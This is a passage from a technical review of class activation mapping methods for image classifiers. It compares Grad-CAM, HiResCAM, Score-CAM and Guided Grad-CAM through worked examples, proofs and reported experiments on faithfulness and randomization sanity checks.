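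Larger networks didn't reliably give better maps. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes, across all five explanation methods they studied. Of these, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network came first in 11 of those 42.

### Why a map on the object can still be unfaithful

Boxes and masks show where a person sees the object, but a network may rely on something else. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water. That map would fail every test based on boxes, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the boat would pass.

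Grids of photographs reduce this problem but don't remove it. In an example from Rao and colleagues, two dogs of different breeds are in opposite corners of the grid, and the maps for one dog also highlight the other. This lowers the localization score, even though the dogs share features and the second did influence the first one's class score. Their version with separate classifiers prevents this influence, so it can prove that brightness in the wrong photograph is unfaithful, but not whether brightness within the right photograph is in the right place.

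A network can also rely on the wrong features of the right object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. In these pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. A box around the person wouldn't reveal this problem, because the highlighted regions are on the person. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement is better evidence than the position of the highlighted regions that the network had relied on gender.

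## Where Grad-CAM's map departs from the model's evidence

Testing Grad-CAM on networks where the right answer is known is stricter than comparing its maps with outlines drawn by people. In some networks, simple arithmetic gives the exact contribution of every cell in the last feature maps. In others, researchers have cut the connections from part of the picture, so that part cannot contribute to the class score.

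### Averaging discards position

In a simple example, one feature map has two cells, with values 2 and 4. The slope of the class score is 3 at the first cell and −1 at the second. If the only layer above is linear and has no bias, these slopes are its weights, and the score is 2 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 2. The first cell raises the score by 6 and the second lowers it by 4.

Grad-CAM averages the slopes, which gives the channel a weight of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and multiplies both cells by it:

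| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 |
| Slope | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM map | 2 | 4 |
| HiResCAM map, before the ReLU | 6 | −4 |
| HiResCAM map, after the ReLU | 6 | 0 |

The brightest cell in the Grad-CAM map is the one that lowered the score. The final ReLU can't correct this because averaging the gradients has already removed the minus sign.

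HiResCAM skips Grad-CAM's averaging and multiplies each cell by its own slope, like the cell-by-cell product in the localization tests. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that HiResCAM's map is exact for any network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. Such a network's score is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a bias, and HiResCAM adds up the terms of that sum over the channels to get the value at each location.

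In networks with global average pooling before the fully connected layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, because the class score's gradient is the same at every position in a feature map. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't cover it. HiResCAM's products only estimate the contributions in that network, though they still weight each position by its own gradient.

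To measure the effect of averaging, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. They compared the maps with the true contributions on photographs from the PASCAL collection. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the contributions for all 20 classes, most of all for aeroplanes and birds. HiResCAM's error was necessarily zero, because its formula defines the contributions in these networks.

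Grad-CAM still did better than HiResCAM when the maps were compared with the object itself. On the altered ResNet, the overlap between the maps and people's outlines of the object (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the averages were 29.4% and 28.9%. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, with five judging each pair. For most classes, the workers more often described the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Judging the maps by outlines or human impressions would therefore have favored Grad-CAM, even though its maps misrepresented the evidence the network used.

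Such errors could mislead a doctor. In chest CT examples, a network predicted two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, making it seem that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

### Bright regions that the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier whose scores don't depend on the bottom of the picture. They removed the fifth max-pooling layer from a network modelled on VGG-16, so that its first fully connected layer received grids of 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. Cells higher up still respond to pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, can't affect the score at all.

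The classifier still worked. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable strip below. For one set, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined parts of two ImageNet photographs. For the other, they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. To score how much of a map lay in the strip, they took the square root of the summed squares of its values there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, and a faithful map 0%.

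| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean slope | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted mean of the positive slopes | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without the channel | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | Score when the feature map masks the picture | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | A separate slope for each cell | 0% | 0% |

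The four methods that failed all give each channel one weight for the whole grid. If a channel for fur gets a positive weight because of the upper animal, the map also highlights the lower animal's fur. HiResCAM avoids this because the gradients in the bottom nine rows are zero. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM fail even though they don't use gradients, so the problem is the single weight rather than how it is calculated.

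Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about an untrained network, with one convolutional layer, one max-pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. If the network has V filters, and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell p satisfies

E[L(p)] ≥ C · (V − 20)/√V · ‖m_p‖,

where ‖m_p‖ is the size of the pixel values under the cell and C is a positive constant that depends on the grid and the spread of the random weights. The expected map is therefore positive wherever the picture isn't black, including the half that the network ignores.

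This theorem is weaker evidence than the trained classifier that the problem matters in practice. Random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at a cell averages to zero over many random networks. The ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average.

### When maps for different classes overlap

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's maps for a network's top two predictions passed Williamson and colleagues' overlap test only with DenseNet. The test used only the photographs that each network classified correctly from its own random sample of 1,000. Grad-CAM's reputation for separating classes comes largely from pictures like the one of the cat and the dog, where each class appears in a different part of the image.

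Among Grad-CAM's variants, Ablation-CAM passed on one of the same four networks, LayerCAM on two, and Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on three each. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope where that slope is positive, so its failures show that keeping the position of the slopes isn't enough to distinguish classes.

Grad-CAM's one success also depended on the choice of layer. The DenseNet-201 maps came from the network's last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels on average were active for a class. A DenseNet appends each layer's output to the outputs before it, so this convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. When Williamson and colleagues used the layer that combines all 1,920, Grad-CAM failed here too. Only at this combined layer does Grad-CAM give each cell's exact contribution to the score, so the maps that looked more specific to a class left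 out most of the evidence.

Their remedy, CASE, removes from a class's gradient whatever it shares with the classes that the network most often confuses with it. Let g be the gradient of the target's score with respect to the last feature maps, and let ḡ be the average gradient of three such rivals. CASE replaces g by

g′ = g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ,

which is the part of g at right angles to ḡ, and makes the map from g′. With this change, the maps passed the test on all four networks.

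The small network with the cat and the dog shows when this works. Its scores are F₁ − 0.8 F₂ for the cat and −0.8 F₁ + F₂ for the dog, and adding the same function to both changes no probability. With the dog as the only rival, the cat's maps are as follows (the value on the cat comes first, then the value on the dog):

| Added to both scores | Weights of F₁ and F₂ in the cat score | Grad-CAM | CASE | Cat gradient minus dog gradient |
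|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, −0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.22, 0.18 | 1.8, 0 |
| 5(F₁ + F₂) | 6, 4.2 | 6, 4.2 | 2.05, 0 | 1.8, 0 |
| −2(F₁ + F₂) | −1, −2.8 | 0, 0 | 0.77, 0 | 1.8, 0 |

CASE corrects the second and third maps but spoils the first. In the first, the cat and dog gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so removing the dog's direction removes almost everything that favours the cat over the dog. Classes that a network confuses probably have similar gradients in most cases, which would explain why CASE did well in the experiments. Subtracting the rival class's gradient instead, as in the softmax contrast of Wang and Wang, gives the same map in all three rows.

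The blank map in the third row is an example of what *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) calls "sign collapse". The weights for a class can all be negative even when the network recognizes the class well, because a function added to all the class scores cancels in the softmax. Oh and Noh copy the layers after the feature maps and train the copy to give a separate yes-or-no answer for every class. The added function would change those answers, so training the copy determines it.

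On ImageNet, this raised the share of photographs that Grad-CAM localized correctly with VGG-16 from 37.0% to 44.7%. The share fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with ResNet-50 and from 34.6% to 33.7% with Inception-v3. The new maps explain the copy rather than the original layers, which still make the prediction.

More specific maps weren't more faithful in the experiments on CASE. Williamson and colleagues blanked out the brightest 5% of each map and measured how far the network's confidence fell:

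| Network | Grad-CAM | CASE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| DenseNet | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| ResNet | 0.136 | 0.141 |
| VGG | 0.133 | 0.132 |

None of the four differences was statistically significant. This is plausible because evidence shared by two classes can strongly affect both scores. For example, a bird's wings may support two similar species, and covering them would weaken either prediction without explaining why the network preferred one species.

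The overlap results limit the claim that Grad-CAM is class-discriminative but don't refute it, because the two guesses were often different labels for the same object. Grad-CAM can help find the cat next to the dog and still be a poor guide to why a network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat.

### When the channel weights vanish

A Grad-CAM map can also go blank because the slopes themselves are zero. In the earlier example of saturation, the cat score was 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and either fur or pointed ears was enough to bring it to 1. Now let x₁ and x₂ be the means of two feature maps, one for fur and one for ears. When both means are 1, the ReLU is off, so all the slopes and both channel weights are zero. The feature maps are bright at the fur and the ears, but Grad-CAM multiplies them by zero. HiResCAM gives the same blank map.

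If the software uses class scores, a network with global average pooling and a single linear layer doesn't have this problem, because each slope is constant regardless of the score. If the software uses probabilities, the slopes shrink as the class's probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.999, the slope of the probability with respect to its own class score is only about 0.001.

Score-CAM avoids vanishing slopes by not using gradients. For each channel, it takes these steps:

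1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the picture and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the picture by this mask, which darkens the regions where the channel didn't respond.
3. Run the network on the masked picture and record the class score, minus the score of a baseline picture.

A softmax over the channels turns the recorded differences into weights, and the map is the weighted sum of the feature maps. The choice of baseline doesn't affect these weights, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves a softmax unchanged. In the example, the mask for fur alone and the mask for ears alone each give a score of 1, so each channel gets a weight of one half and both regions appear in the map.

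Another problem is that the softmax makes every weight positive. In the network with the cat and the dog, the two masked pictures have cat scores of 1 and −0.8, so the weights are 0.86 and 0.14. The dog gets 14% of the brightness in the cat's map, whereas Grad-CAM correctly gives it none. Score-CAM is also slow, because VGG-16 needs 512 extra runs for one map. In timings from *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024), it took roughly 40 times as long as Grad-CAM.

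Expected Grad-CAM, proposed by Buono and colleagues, keeps the gradients but uses other pictures along with the photograph. It samples one from a reference set, picks a random point on the straight line between the two, and computes the slopes at the last feature maps there. It repeats this many times, scales the slopes by the layer's response to the difference between the two pictures, adds some smoothing and averages the results. In the example with fur and ears, a reference of (0, 0) gives each cue an average slope of one half, as with Integrated Gradients, so the map is no longer blank.

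Buono and colleagues gradually brightened 25 ImageNet photographs from black to show that saturation occurs in practice. The outputs of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet levelled off early, and the activations of the layer that Grad-CAM uses eventually changed little too. These curves don't establish that the channel weights had vanished. ResNet-50 has a pooled linear head, so its gradients at that layer are constant even though its curves flatten. If earlier layers saturate, the feature maps stop growing but keep their high values, and Grad-CAM multiplies them by weights that have not vanished.

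The gains from the two repairs were modest. Buono and colleagues report these scores on the insertion test, where higher is better:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Expected Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| AlexNet | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Expected Grad-CAM helped most on VGG-16, where the fully connected layers can saturate, and least on ResNet-50. The slopes on ResNet-50 are constant, so averaging them changes nothing, and any real gain there must come from the scaling or the smoothing. These could also account for some of the gain on VGG-16. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, so vanishing slopes can't affect it, yet it did worse than Grad-CAM on VGG-16. Either saturation was uncommon on VGG-16, or Score-CAM's masking did more harm than Grad-CAM's gradients.

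*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) also attributes Grad-CAM's partial coverage of objects to saturation. Its method removes the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map and blends the rest with a Score-CAM map, favouring the larger value where the two agree. But the paper's main results are for ResNet-50. The gradients of a class score can't vanish at that network's last feature maps, so incomplete maps there need another explanation. The network may have relied on one part of the object.

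### Coarse cells with wide receptive fields

No choice of weights can add detail that the feature maps lack. In VGG-16, each cell of the last grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a lamp post four pixels wide fills a quarter of a column of cells. Even if the map highlighted exactly the right cells, three quarters of the highlighted area would be off the post. HiResCAM's grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's, although its name is short for "High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping".

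Draelos and Carin's segmentation results are consistent with this limit. In both networks, Grad-CAM's overlap with the outline was lowest for bicycles and chairs. On the altered ResNet, it was about 15% for each, compared with 48% for buses. HiResCAM did about as badly, with 16% for bicycles and 13% for chairs, so averaging isn't the cause. The coarse grid probably contributes, but a network might also recognize a bicycle by its wheels alone, in which case even a perfectly sharp map would miss the frame.

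A less visible problem is that each cell depends on far more of the picture than the square it covers. In the classifier with the unusable strip, the fully connected layers receive only the top five rows of cells, which cover the top 80 rows of pixels. The centre of the fifth row is about 72 pixels from the top. Each cell's receptive field is 196 pixels high, so the cells in that row respond to pixels up to 98 rows further down, to about row 170, where the unusable strip begins.

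HiResCAM's enlarged map is dark from row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the picture, but only 24% of the picture cannot affect the score. The other 37% can affect it but can never light up. This doesn't break HiResCAM's guarantee, which is that the map identifies which cells contributed to the score, not which pixels made those cells respond. Grad-CAM has the same limitation, even in networks where its cell values are exact, so a bright cell over the cat's ear may be responding to pixels on the sofa.

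### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture, often 16 by 16 pixels, as a list of numbers called a token. Its later layers have no convolutional feature maps, so to apply Grad-CAM, software arranges the tokens in their original grid and treats each position in the list as a channel. With 16-by-16 patches, a 224-by-224-pixel picture gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells.

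Grad-CAM can still be computed on a vision transformer, but some of the reasons for trusting it no longer hold. Token values can be negative, so a negative weight can produce a bright cell, and a negative product doesn't necessarily mean that a pattern counts against the class. Attention layers mix information between tokens, so a token may carry information from anywhere in the image. Many vision transformers also compute the class scores from one extra token that belongs to no patch. In these networks, the patch tokens can't affect the score after the last attention layer, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map taken there is blank. The map has to come from an earlier layer.

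Oh and Noh say that Grad-CAM can handle transformers, but Williamson and colleagues left transformers out of their tests because they consider token representations to need different attribution methods. Cedro and Chlebus's results also suggest caution, since the raw gradient ranked pixels better than Grad-CAM for both of their transformers.

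## How Guided Grad-CAM combines the two kinds of map

A Grad-CAM map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" is on the cat, but its cells are too coarse to show whether the network responded to the stripes, the ears or the eyes. To add this detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by a sharp pixel map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. They make the pixel map with guided backpropagation instead of the raw gradient, which changes how the backward signal passes through each ReLU. This change removes most of the speckle but also makes the pixel map depend less on the class.

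### Three rules for the backward signal at a ReLU

Guided backpropagation grew out of deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular unit. They keep that unit's output, set all the others in its layer to zero and send the signal back towards the pixels. The signal passes through convolutions and max-poolings as it does in ordinary backpropagation, so deconvolution differs from backpropagation mainly at the ReLUs. Feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus want their reconstructions to be positive too. They therefore apply a ReLU to the backward signal, whether or not each unit was active in the forward pass.

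Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, tried deconvolution on a network without max-pooling. For units in the higher layers, it gave no sharp, recognizable structure. They fixed this by adding the condition from ordinary backpropagation, so that a signal passes only if it is positive and the unit was active. Here is what the three rules do at four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
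|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Signal arriving from above | −2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Passed by the plain gradient | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Passed by deconvolution | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Passed by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The guided rule drops the −2 at unit 1, although that unit was active and lowered the score. Springenberg and colleagues do this to exclude units that reduce the activation they want to visualize. They note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

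A small network shows how guided backpropagation can differ from the true gradient. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) for the same pixel value x, and the score is the first output minus the second. The score is always 0, so its gradient is also 0. But if x is positive, guided backpropagation passes the signal of 1 through the first unit and blocks the −1 at the second, so the pixel gets a value of 1. A pixel can therefore be bright in a guided map even though changing it has no effect on the score.

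### Why dropping negative signals sharpens the picture

A unit is active when its filter roughly matches the image patch under it. Adding every active filter to the map with a positive weight produces a sum that looks like the patch, but negative weights would destroy the resemblance.

Take a patch of two pixels with values (2, 1), and eight filters that point in all directions: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Four of them respond positively to the patch, namely (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and these four add up to (3, 1). Now suppose the layer has 100 copies of each filter, and a class score gives half of the copies a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1. The rules then give:

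- **Plain gradient:** the active copies cancel, which leaves (0, 0). With random weights, the cancellation would be incomplete and leave noise.
- **Guided backpropagation:** 50 copies of each active filter remain, and their sum is 50 × (3, 1) = (150, 50). After rescaling, this looks much like the patch.
- **Deconvolution:** 50 copies of all eight filters remain, active or not, and they cancel to (0, 0).

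Another class could have its positive weights on a completely different half of the copies, and the guided result would still be (150, 50).

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, make this argument for an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. Their theorems say that, with enough filters, the guided map approximates the input picture for every class, while the plain gradient and deconvolution give random noise. The key step is the average of a random filter w over the cases in which it responds positively to a patch p:

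E[w · 1(w · p > 0)] = (s/√(2π)) · p/‖p‖,

where s is the standard deviation of the weights and 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The average points in the direction of the patch, but its length is the same for faint and strong patches. So the formula suggests a copy of the picture with its contrast evened out, not an exact one. The acknowledgements mention that a colleague found an error in the proof of the guided theorem, which is another reason not to take "approximates the input" too literally.

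Experiments by Nie and colleagues support the main idea. In an untrained network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, the guided map of a tabby cat was recognizable, while the other two maps were noise. When they replaced the convolution with a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, the guided map became noise too. On a smaller version of the photograph, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 filters. A filter that spans few pixels can point in fewer directions, so a modest number of filters can cover them well.

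Adding max-pooling made the deconvolution map recognizable too. The largest value in a pooling window usually comes from an active unit, so max-pooling sends most of the signal to active units, much as the guided rule does. This is consistent with what Springenberg and colleagues found, since they had trouble with deconvolution in a network without max-pooling.

A guided map from a trained VGG-16 reproduces only part of the photograph, because the trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. To find out which layers do the filtering, they kept the trained weights up to the first convolutional layer of the fifth block and randomized everything above it. The guided map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. The map therefore depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, but very little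 on the layers that turn their shared features into separate scores for "tiger cat" and "boxer".

Nie and colleagues also measured how much the maps change with the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two classes at random and computed the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the raw gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They take this as proof that the raw gradient is sensitive to the class, but the distance was also large in an untrained VGG-16, which has learned nothing about any class. Two unrelated speckled maps are far apart even if neither shows where an object is. The small distance between guided backpropagation maps is more informative, because it means the map depends little on the class.

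### Multiplying the two maps

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map L_c, pixel by pixel, by the guided map G_c:

M_c(i) = L_c(i) · G_c(i).

The example below uses one row of six pixels that runs across a cat and then a dog. For simplicity, the guided map is identical for both classes.

| | Cat, pixel 1 | Cat, pixel 2 | Cat, pixel 3 | Dog, pixel 1 | Dog, pixel 2 | Dog, pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
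| Guided map, either class | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM for cat | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product for cat | 0 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM for dog | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Product for dog | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 6 |

Grad-CAM alone determines which animal the product highlights, and the guided map only adds detail inside that region. If two classes had the same Grad-CAM map, as two breeds of cat might, their products would be identical. The product can also hide evidence. The first pixel of the cat has the highest Grad-CAM value but is black in the product because the guided map is zero there, as could happen on a smooth patch of fur.

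Selvaraju and colleagues write that the combined map identifies important features of a tiger cat, such as its stripes, pointy ears and eyes. The stripes are visible in the map, but that is weak evidence that the network used them to recognize a tiger cat. The guided map would probably show stripes wherever the photograph has them, whether they raise the tiger cat score, lower it or don't affect it.

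The values of the product don't have a clear meaning either. Grad-CAM estimates how much each cell contributes to the score. Multiplying that estimate by a true slope would give neither a contribution nor a sensitivity, and the guided map isn't a true slope. In the earlier comparison with occlusion maps, the product did only slightly better than Grad-CAM alone.

Deconvolution can also produce the pixel-level map. Selvaraju and colleagues got similar results with it but preferred guided backpropagation because its maps were generally less noisy and had fewer artefacts.

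Some uses of Guided Grad-CAM need only the region it highlights. For example, VGG-16 classified one photograph as "sandbar" when the correct class was "volcano". Selvaraju and colleagues made a map for each class and found that the "sandbar" map marked the foreground, while the "volcano" map marked the volcano. These locations alone make the mistake understandable, regardless of what the fine lines mean.

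### What people could tell from the maps

To test whether people can tell which class a map belongs to, Selvaraju and colleagues chose PASCAL photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object. They made maps with VGG-16 and AlexNet and showed them to 43 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. They collected nine answers per method for each of 90 image-category pairs.

| Pixel map | Correct on its own | Correct after multiplication by Grad-CAM |
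|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% | 61.23% |

Selvaraju and colleagues explain in a shorter version of the paper that the workers had to choose between the two categories in the photograph. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. Guided Grad-CAM was 16.79 points better than guided backpropagation but only about 11 points better than guessing.

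Guided backpropagation did worse than guessing, possibly by chance. If the 810 answers per method were independent, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points. But nine people looking at the same map tend to give similar answers, so it is more cautious to use the number of maps as the sample size. With 90 maps, the standard error is about five points, which makes guided backpropagation's result compatible with guessing and puts Guided Grad-CAM's about two standard errors above it.

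The two pixel maps reached the same accuracy once multiplied by Grad-CAM, as we would expect if only Grad-CAM separates the classes. But the paper also says that Guided Grad-CAM did best of all the methods, which contradicts a tie, so one of the two statements may be a mistake. The study didn't include Grad-CAM on its own, so it can't show whether the added detail made the class easier or harder for people to recognize.

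A second study tested whether the maps help people judge which of two networks is more reliable. VGG-16 classifies PASCAL images better than AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that participants couldn't compare the networks by their answers. They showed 54 workers one map from each network and asked for a rating from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

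Most of this preference already appeared with guided backpropagation, whose maps depend little on the class. The workers may simply have trusted the cleaner picture. AlexNet's first layer moves 11×11-pixel filters in steps of four pixels, and Zeiler and Fergus found that such large steps cause artefacts in pictures of the next layer's features. VGG-16 moves 3×3-pixel filters one pixel at a time, so its maps could look better for reasons unrelated to how well it recognizes objects. A fairer test would compare two networks with the same layers but different accuracy.

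Studies of saliency maps in general have had mixed results. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers several in which people had to predict whether an AI system would be right. Saliency maps helped in two of these studies and didn't help in two others. In another, they helped only with the system's wrong predictions.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

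*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* provides perhaps the best-known evidence against Guided Grad-CAM. Its randomization tests check whether a map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. The main experiment used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 stages from the class scores down to the first layer. A second version randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. The paper also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

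Raw-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the network were given random weights, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, however many layers were random. For example, in a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, the guided map made with the trained weights is nearly indistinguishable from the one made with completely random weights.

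A different test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. The raw-gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

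The paper shows that the maps that fail look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Any method that multiplies by something resembling the picture runs a similar risk. For instance, multiplying each pixel by its slope gave maps in which a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, even though the signs of the values were already unrelated to those in the original maps.

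Grad-CAM's success depends on how similarity is measured, so it is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. By a common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM was among the methods that changed least, close to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that the measures did not match the visual impression for some methods.

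SSIM compares two maps A and B within small windows. A simplified version of the formula, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give it, is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where the μ's are the means in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² the variances, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is nearly flat within a window of 5 by 5 pixels, the size used in the tests. All the σ's are then close to zero, and the second factor is close to C₂/C₂ = 1 even if the two maps have nothing to do with each other. This may explain much of Grad-CAM's high similarity, though someone would have to repeat the test with a coarser measure to be sure.

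### Objections to the randomization test

The same formula gives noisy maps an advantage. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the second factor becomes C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With variances of 1 and a C₂ of 0.01, this is about 0.005, or almost no similarity. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with fixed means and no negative covariance, those with zero covariance get the lowest expected SSIM. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do very well on the test. So the raw gradient's low similarity could partly reflect its noise, and we can't use the test to rank methods.

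Binder and colleagues also object to the randomization itself, because when only the top layers are random, the lower ones still respond to the same things. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should be dark in a faithful map both before and after randomization. They randomized the upper layers of a VGG-16 in five different ways and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of the score back through the network. The lake and the grass stayed irrelevant, while faces and outlines stayed prominent. In a ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connections go around that layer, so a faithful map shouldn't change much.

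This is a good defence of maps that change only a little when some layers are random. It doesn't explain why a guided map stays nearly the same when every layer is random, as with the X-ray of the hand, because no trained layer is left to preserve anything.

Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation did much better than the raw gradient on a faithfulness test that replaces regions of the photograph with blurred copies. This shows that guided maps can help identify which regions matter. But the test used patches of 15 by 15 pixels, so it provides little evidence about whether the individual lines in a guided map are in the right place.

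Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the pictures instead. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit. The maps of the trained and the random network would then look alike, and both could be right. They see the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. To separate the two, they designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to something different from what a random one does:

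- **Half digits:** a network had to tell complete digits from digits without their lower half. For complete digits, its guided maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes:** some pictures also contained a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.
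- **Pairs of photographs:** each picture joined a photograph from one group of five classes, such as "espresso", to one from another group, such as "baboon". Only the first group determined the label. After further training on these pairs, an 18-layer residual network reached an accuracy of about 77%, and its maps highlighted only the photograph that mattered. Before that training, they had highlighted both.

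The raw gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer either based on such tests. They judged the maps by looking at examples rather than measuring their similarity, but the differences they saw refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned.

Their results are compatible with partial image recovery. In the pairs task, the baboon never affects the correct answer, so training can teach the shared layers to stop responding to it, which removes it from the guided map of every class. By contrast, a classifier that has to recognize both cats and dogs must keep responding to both when they appear in one photograph. Guided Grad-CAM needs to separate two classes within one network, and none of the three tasks tests whether the guided factor can do this.

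Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new kind of transformer and reports how two types of correlation fall as more layers are randomized. A large drop in correlation is reassuring only if other evidence shows the maps aren't mostly noise.

### What the fine detail can be used for

The lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map can help a person recognize what is inside the region Grad-CAM marks. They also carry some information about the network, since the trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the picture they don't respond to. But the lines don't show which visible details support the class. A dark spot doesn't prove that a detail had no effect, because the guided rule discards every negative signal.

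To test whether the stripes matter, one could smooth them out in the photograph, keep the average colour of the fur and measure how far the score for "tiger cat" falls. To test whether the guided factor adds anything that the photograph doesn't already show, one could replace it with the output of an edge detector. If that version did as well in deletion tests and in tests with people, the detail in the original map would add little information about the classifier's decision.

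Other methods, such as *VisualBackProp* (2016), are designed to show detail without the guided rule. VisualBackProp was first developed for networks that steer cars. It starts from the last convolutional feature maps and works back to the pixels, increasing the resolution along the way. It avoids noisy gradients by using the values of the feature maps instead, but the class score doesn't enter the calculation, so the map can't distinguish the cat from the dog.

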